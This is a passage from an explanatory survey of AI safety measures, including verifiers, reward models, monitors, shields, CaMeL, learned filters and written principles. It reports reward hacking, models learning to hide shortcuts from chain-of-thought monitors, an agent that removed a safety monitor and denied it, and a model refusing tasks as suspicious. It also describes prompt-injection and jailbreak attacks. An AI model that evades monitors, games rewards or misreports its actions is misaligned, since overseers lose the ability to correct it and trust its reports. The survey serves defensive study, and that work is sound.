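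Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programming tasks. They used unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs against the correct ones. Unit tests are fixed rules, but like a learned judge they accept some bad programs, because they can miss bugs. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed the standard ones.

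Weaker models were more likely to produce programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some were so prone to this that even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of 2024. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a high enough penalty it was sometimes zero, meaning the developer would have done better not to use the model.

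The effect came largely from problems with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from the limit. They leave open what would happen if language models wrote the tests. Testing could then improve with more computation, but some of the added tests could be wrong.

### Choosing the highest score

A learned judge usually gives a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers. It depends more on the judge's accuracy than picking an accepted answer at random does, because a high score may mean the answer is excellent or that the judge has badly overrated it.

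Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then used the smaller models to select answers and checked how the large one scored them.

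As n grew, the true score, meaning the large model's, first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed a simple formula:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual output. Its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly as n increases. α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors lower it. The score peaks when d is α/(2β).

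The values below are invented to show the shape. α is 1 in both columns, and the second judge's β is half the first's.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True score, β = 0.25 | True score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

The score peaks at an n of about 150 with the first judge, but with the second it would keep rising until n reached about 24 million. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore make far more search worthwhile.

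Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall in reinforcement learning, described by a slightly different formula.

Larger judges did better, and α and β changed smoothly with the judge's size. More training data helped too, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a stronger model did not exploit the judge more. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the answers with one five times as large, the true score peaked at almost the same d. This is encouraging for using small judges to supervise large models, but they tested only two sizes of the model that wrote the answers.

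If each score were the true quality plus some well-behaved random noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still choose better answers on average, though quality would rise more slowly than the scores. A fall in quality therefore means that the judge makes worse errors than this among the highest-scoring answers. For example, it may rate a few strange answers far too highly.

### What newer work adds about the top scores

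*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the practical limit for imperfect reward models at roughly 64 to 256 samples, after which accuracy levels off or falls. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but other work suggests that there is no general number. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that accuracy can keep improving as long as correct answers dominate the very highest scores, even if the judge is wrong quite often at lower scores.

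One remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that with ordinary best-of-n sampling, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as more answers were sampled. Its method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The method lowers an answer's score when this prediction is poor, because the answer is then probably unusual.

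Safety systems often use one learned judge to filter out unsafe answers and a second, a reward model, to rank the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when the filter lets a few unsafe answers through and the reward model ranks them highly.

In the simplest simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The unsafe answers that passed were worse on average, but the reward model's scores for them varied much more, so a few got very high scores. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from about 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe share close to 2%.

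A larger search is more likely to find a rare correct answer and, for the same reason, a rare mistake. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate, a search over 500 candidates will return an unsafe answer 99% of the time. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the filter's average error is, although a smaller error means the search has to be larger before it does.

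Their test with a real language model produced a milder result. They gave it harmful requests and sampled up to 256 answers to each. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers returned rose from 9.1% for a single sample to 13.4% for 256. With a different reward model, and exactly the same answers and filter, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. So the ranking alone determined whether more search made the system safer or more dangerous. (A third model decided which answers counted as unsafe, and it can make mistakes too.)

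Wachi and colleagues also tried limiting how strongly the system could favour high-scoring answers. This guarantees that the risk stays below a fixed bound however many answers the system samples, but it can't remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. It also reduces the benefit of a good ranking. With the better reward model, the limited system returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n sampling.

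### Saffron-1 and tree search for safety

In tree search, the judge scores unfinished answers as well as finished ones, so that the system can drop a bad answer early. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that, for safety, tree search did worse than best-of-n sampling with the same amount of computation, although it had worked very well in games.

They used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a safety judge with 1 billion. They attacked the model with a method that reliably gets it to answer harmful requests, and measured how often the attack still succeeded when the system searched for safe answers. At a budget of around 90 TFLOP, or 90 trillion arithmetic operations, the results were:

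| Method | How it searches | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | Looks ahead along several continuations | About 0.8 |
| Beam search | Extends several partial answers and keeps the best | About 0.7 |
| Best-of-n sampling | Writes complete answers and keeps the best | About 0.5 |

Qiu and colleagues blame the computation the judge requires. Best-of-n sampling calls the judge once per answer, while tree search calls it for every continuation considered at every step, so even a small judge uses much of the compute budget. When they doubled the number of continuations beam search considered, from two to four, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

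They also point out that a shortcut from mathematics doesn't work for safety questions. If a model tries to solve an equation 20 times and gets the answer 7 in 14 of those attempts, 7 is probably right, and no judge is needed. But 20 replies to a harmful request will all be worded differently, so there is no most common answer to choose.

Their remedy, Saffron-1, is a judge that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at once. It can score 20 continuations of a sentence in one call, while an ordinary judge needs 20 calls. Qiu and colleagues made it by retraining the original judge on 4 million of its own scores. They forbid the search from using tokens that never appeared in that training data, because their scores would be arbitrary. They also store the calculations for the beginning of an answer so that all its continuations can share them.

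With the same budget for every method, Saffron-1 had the lowest attack success on both sets of harmful requests:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

It also kept improving with more search. On the second set, attack success fell from 82.7% when the search kept one partial answer at a time to 33.6% when it kept 64. This is fairly good evidence that a safety measure can improve with computation without any change to what people wrote. It also shows that a more elaborate search isn't always a better use of computation.

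Saffron-1 reduces the computation needed for judging but doesn't make the judgments more accurate. It was trained to copy the original judge, and most of its scores are within one point of the original's on a scale from −10 to 10. If the original judge overrates some kind of harmful answer, Saffron-1 will probably do the same, and a wide enough search might find such an answer. At a width of 64, this problem had not yet outweighed the benefits of searching, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. The method also protects only models that people use through the developer's own service, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the search.

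### Training against a judge

Unlike search, training changes the model. If a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model can learn what the judge tends to miss.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that is rewarded for completing its task and penalised when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 1 extra point, the penalty is 10, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. The expected penalty is 2, so the agent scores higher by obeying. If training makes the agent better at avoiding detection, so that the monitor catches only 5%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the agent scores higher by breaking the rule. More training has made the agent less safe, although neither the rule nor the monitor has changed. Dalrymple's objection to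 verifier rewards rests on a similar worry.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that increasing the penalty involves a trade-off. Its experiments studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut the reward's designers did not intend. Weak penalties did not stop the shortcuts at all. Stronger penalties suppressed them, but a penalty that dominates the reward may mainly teach the model to avoid the monitor.

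The choice is especially awkward for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model, far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. Using the monitor as part of the reward also improved the model, as long as training did not optimize too strongly against the monitor. Under stronger optimization, the model can learn to keep hacking and hide it, as *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) notes in describing that line of work.

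Google found a similar effect by accident. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

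If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning might have reported an improvement. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this episode as an example of why.

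A stronger monitor can't fully make up for this, because the reasoning may no longer contain the evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with faulty rewards, then had a weak model and a much stronger one read their reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stronger monitor improved two measures of detection by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. It did well when the reasoning still contained a draft of the solution, but often the reasoning had shrunk to a few uninformative phrases or looked obedient.

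### Whether judges can grow with what they judge

A judge is a trained model, so developers can make it larger as the systems it judges get stronger. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, but that the judge also needs data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how performance depends on both the amount of optimisation and the number of comparisons used to train the judge. The formula closely fitted the paper's results for judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As in the earlier experiments, a larger model supplied the comparisons, which made them cheap. When only people can say which answer is better, someone has to pay for each comparison, and better computers alone don't improve this training data.

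Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to get more out of the same human judgment. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which one has won. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

Suppose one AI claims that a large computer program is secure, and supports this claim with two smaller claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million small claims, too many for a person to check. But if the main claim is false and the logic connecting the levels is sound, at least one of the two claims below it must also be false. The AI's opponent points to that one, then to a false claim below it, and after 20 rounds the judge has to check only one small claim.

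The formal version of this argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can use evidence from one AI to settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes deciding which player can force a win from a given Hex position, on a board of any size. Nobody knows a short proof that works for every such position, but two perfect players can settle the question by finishing the game, and the judge only has to see who connects their sides.

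The argument depends heavily on perfect play. Two debaters trained against each other may share blind spots, as in KataGo's games against itself, where neither side attacked a vulnerable ring of stones.

Critics have also raised the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest AI could present a 1,000-step argument containing one mistake that no one, including the AI itself, can find. The honest AI may know that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the mistake, so the honest AI has no good way to refute the argument.

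Prover-estimator debate, a newer version, changes the rules to deal with this problem. One AI breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to name the faulty step. *The Sweet Lesson* mentions this as a way to provably avoid the problem. But such proofs are about ideal players, and *The Sweet Lesson* also asks whether AI systems trained on these games would settle into the behaviour the theory predicts. If they did, debate would be a judge that improves with computation, because longer debates between stronger systems could settle harder questions for the same person.

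AI systems that grade proofs written in ordinary language, like the ones readers used on Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are a simpler case of judges that improve along with what they judge. A better model can presumably find subtler mistakes, and a longer search can cover more of a long proof.

These graders are much more useful for rejecting a proof than for accepting one. When a grader flags a particular line as not following, a mathematician can check that line without having to trust the grader. When the grader finds no errors, the mathematician has no specific line to check. The proof may be correct, or it may contain a kind of mistake the grader misses, and running the same grader for longer may not reveal which. Approving an AI's plan as safe has the same difficulty, because a judge that finds no danger gives people nothing specific to check.

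## Safety constraints from fixed rules to written principles

Besides having a judge decide whether a whole plan is safe, developers can set safety constraints on particular things, such as the words a chatbot may print, the moves a robot may make, or the people an AI agent may email. Some constraints require people to foresee each dangerous case, while others need only a general principle that a program or model applies.

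### Hand-written rules and word filters

The simplest constraint is a list of forbidden words. A program blocks any message that contains one of them. This takes almost no computation, and a user who asks why the program blocked a message can get an exact answer.

People can mean harm without using any particular word. A filter that blocks "poison" stops a parent who asks whether the berries their child ate contain poison, but not someone who asks what to slip into a rival's tea. If a dangerous request has five key words, and each has three synonyms, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to word it, and a sixth such word raises that to 4,096.

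False alarms are another problem. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter blocks half of the dangerous messages and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million messages, it blocks 50 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Hand-written rules work much better when a program can measure the harm directly. A £100 daily spending limit for a shopping agent needs no list of synonyms. It holds however clever the agent becomes, provided the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it.

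Some hand-written rules become obsolete, as Sutton would predict. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, as the larger Ring-Zero model did.

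### Shields

A shield is a program that uses a specification and a model of the environment to calculate which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program without a shield could do damage while learning.

For example, a robot might move one square at a time, up, down or sideways, around a warehouse with nine squares:

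```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

Square I is a stairwell, and square F is a conveyor belt that always carries the robot to I. People supply the map and the rule that the robot must never enter I. Working backwards, the shield marks I as unsafe and then F, without needing a separate rule for F, because the robot can't escape from there. The marking stops there because the robot has a move that avoids both squares from every other square. The shield forbids the moves from C to F, from E to F and from H to I, and allows the other 16.

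The robot can use any learning method to choose among those 16 moves, and the guarantee holds from the start of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield forbids an action only if, according to the model of the environment, taking it could leave the learner unable to avoid breaking the rule.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must stay in position for three seconds. The program turned these facts into a game with 602 states and found that the controller must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, bringing 93 litres to 99. Within such limits, a learner can look for the cheapest way to keep the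 water hot.

A shield must account for everything that is possible in its model, so a vague model leads it to forbid useful actions. A detailed model can take too much computation, because each extra yes-or-no fact about the environment can double the number of states. Adding 20 such facts could turn 602 states into about 631 million. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites later extensions of shields to uncertain environments and to ones whose workings the designers don't know.

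More computation lets a shield use a larger model, but people usually have to supply that model. A learner may also come to depend on its shield. In one version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the learner receives the reward for the safe action, so it isn't trained to avoid the unsafe one. Removing the shield because the learner had always behaved well would therefore be a mistake.

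### Permission and data-flow designs

A shield of this kind is impractical for an AI agent that reads email and web pages, because nobody can list all the states of the internet. Designers can instead limit what this material can influence. Their main worry is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in it and the agent follows them.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, divides the agent between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, Julie. A planning model sees the request but not the applicants' records. It writes a program that fetches the records, has a second model summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie. The second model reads the records but can't use any tools. If an applicant has hidden an instruction to email everything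 to a stranger, the program has no step that does so. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and can enforce policies about who may receive it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost on 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, in which a lead agent gave work to several specialised agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack:

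| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1 lost about half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, GPT-5.5 lost 15%, and Claude Fable 5 lost 7%. The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because it refused the others as suspicious.

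Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever the plumber's email requests, the planning model can't know which steps to include. The safety tax on this design has fallen as models improved, presumably because stronger models write programs that allow for more possibilities. The design itself has not changed.

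CaMeL also cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. When the lead agent copied text from a web page into its request to another agent, that agent treated the text as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

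None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a strong enough model doesn't need CaMeL, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large separate test had some success against every leading model.

The experiment used no policies about who may receive data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's checks for such policies halves its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. The paper also found that CaMeL can label a result as public even when it reveals secret information. For example, if a program skips a step only when a customer is rich, the missing step reveals something about the customer's balance, but CaMeL may still label the result as public. If an attacker can also learn whether CaMeL blocked each attempt, ten attempts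 could narrow a balance down to one of 1,024 ranges.

Their alternative tracks such information too, and they proved its security properties in Lean. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs show that labels follow the data correctly, but people still have to decide which data is secret and where it may go.

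*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a language for rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent that charges a customer to eventually send a receipt. CaMeL's policies can't easily express such rules because they apply to one action at a time.

People have to write more policies when an agent gets new tools, but not when someone words an attack in a new way, which is a large advantage over a word filter.

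### Learned filters

Data-flow rules don't help when the user is the attacker. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon is giving it an instruction, and the answer itself is harmful. For such cases, Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous conversations. People write a "constitution" that describes what is and isn't acceptable, and language models use it to generate many training examples.

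The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both drawbacks. The older system judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer in a way that made sense only alongside the question. A newer filter therefore reads both together. To save computation, a lightweight filter checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more computation. In the final system, the lightweight filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as it writes.

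| System | Computation (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older system still added about a quarter to the computation needed to run a model, the final one would add less than 1%. The probe needs little computation because the protected model has already done most of it. In one worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The mistakes of a probe and a separate filter are also less alike than those of two separate filters, so combining a probe with a filter works well, as Dung and Mai's argument about independent safeguards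 would suggest.

The evidence for greater security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain part of the difference. Nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in the test. Experts outside the main test did find such methods for the version just before the final system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

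Even a successful disguise can make the answer less useful. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of PhD-level science, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another.

These gains came from engineers' ideas and better underlying models as well as computation, and the final system uses far less computation than the first. People would also have to write new text for a new kind of danger. But the probe uses whatever the protected model has learned about harm, and the part people designed only reads that knowledge and blocks the answer.

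### Written principles and longer reasoning

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, builds the constraint into the model by training it to reason about written safety principles. Someone who asks how to get into a locked car may be a thief or may have left the keys inside. The model can consider which principle applies instead of looking for a forbidden phrase.

If this works, more reasoning should make the model harder to trick. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied how long the models reasoned but didn't train them against the attacks.

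In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text in a marked section. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In some runs the attacker was a program that could learn from its failures over up to 25 attempts. When the model reasoned for longer, the attacks usually succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. Longer reasoning also helped when a model had to look up a fact on a web page that contained misleading instructions.

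This was a notable change because making models bigger had done little for robustness. Zaremba and colleagues cite one comparison in which models trained with more computation were easier to trick.

The results were less encouraging for realistic safety policies, which are often ambiguous. For example, a policy may forbid help with plagiarism but allow general information about it, and even human graders disagreed about whether some answers went too far. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy. Longer reasoning did not reliably stop them, because it can help a model apply a clear policy more carefully but can't remove a loophole in the policy itself.

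Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements: the model must distinguish instructions from data, someone must have written suitable rules, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. They found that longer reasoning helps the model apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. The other three requirements still depend on training and on what people write.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if attackers can't see the reasoning. When they can, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If each sentence of reasoning had an independent 2% chance of containing a dangerous detail, the chance of at least one appearing would be 18% in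 ten sentences and 87% in a hundred. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy, because some models use tools while they reason and attackers can sometimes extract the hidden text.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning at test time adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training. Training against attacks widens the range of cases in which the model can follow its safety instructions, so reasoning can help in more of them. Test-time computation therefore complements safety training but doesn't replace it.

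Longer reasoning also costs money on every request, including harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledges that deliberative alignment doesn't fully prevent a model from learning shortcuts instead of the principles.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants models to adapt to people's preferences.

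OpenAI kept its firm limits when it rewrote its rulebook, though the rewrite looks like a concession to the bitter lesson. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that the "red-line" principles, the commitments on human safety and human rights in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), are unchanged. Some of these bind the company itself, such as its promise never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose.

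Users can now explicitly override the previously firm rule that a model must control the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets this, although Claude Opus told him that it probably made no practical difference. He also disagrees that the "love humanity" and "be curious" sections, which OpenAI removed, were only matters of style.

A new firm rule leaves less to the model's judgment. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. A more capable model might be better at recognising tests, but mistaking a real task for a test even once could do real damage.

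OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A written limit works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it, whereas CaMeL's checks and a payment system's spending limit operate outside the model.

### Why some limits might stay fixed

In March 2026, OpenAI considered whether a sufficiently capable model could work out the right behaviour from a short instruction to be helpful and safe. It answered that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, where everyone can agree on what counts as success. But intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off values against each other. With only that instruction, the model would decide what it should refuse, and people would have no text to debate or revise.

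Firm limits also make sense when a mistake could do great harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask for details of a dangerous virus, nearly all of them for good reasons, and each refusal loses 1 unit of usefulness. A fixed rule against answering loses about 10,000 units. A model that judges each request might make only one mistake, but if that mistake does harm equal to 50,000 units, the fixed rule is better. A mistake in tone does very little harm, so developers can safely leave tone to the model. OpenAI's decision to retire style rules and keep firm boundaries fits this reasoning.

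The same calculation shows how a fixed limit could become outdated. If the model's judgment became ten times as reliable, the expected harm from its mistakes would fall to 5,000 units, and the rule would do more harm than it prevented. Before removing the rule, people would need good evidence that the improvement was real and held up against attackers who search for the rare requests the model misjudges. An error rate of one in 100,000 is much harder to measure than a rate of one in ten.

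A fixed limit can also benefit from computation. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped most reliably with clear rules, so a short, precise limit may gain more from a stronger model than a vague value does. But a precise rule can do harm if it is wrong. A ban on discussing a toxin would also stop a model from helping a doctor treat someone exposed to it. This is a good reason to keep firm limits few and reserve them for harms that people can describe clearly.

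The table applies the three questions about structure to each kind of constraint:

| Constraint | Does it improve with computation alone? | Must people write more as the task grows? | Would a stronger learner do as well without it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | No | Yes, for each new wording | Yes, usually better | Many false alarms |
| Shield | Only by handling a larger model of the environment | Yes, to describe the environment | Perhaps, but without the guarantee | Too cautious if the model is vague |
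| CaMeL | Stronger models complete more tasks with it | Yes, for new tools but not new attacks | On known attacks, perhaps | 7% to 51% of completed tasks for the stronger models, before policies |
| Learned filter | Partly, through better underlying models | Yes, for each new kind of danger | It may recognise the harm but still answer | 0.05% of requests refused, and some computation |
| Written principles | Yes, where the rules are clear | Yes, to settle ambiguous cases | It needs less advice on method, but people still have to choose the values | Longer reasoning on every request |
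| Firm limit | The text doesn't, but models may follow it better | Only for new kinds of serious harm | Only if people can verify its judgment | Some legitimate requests refused |
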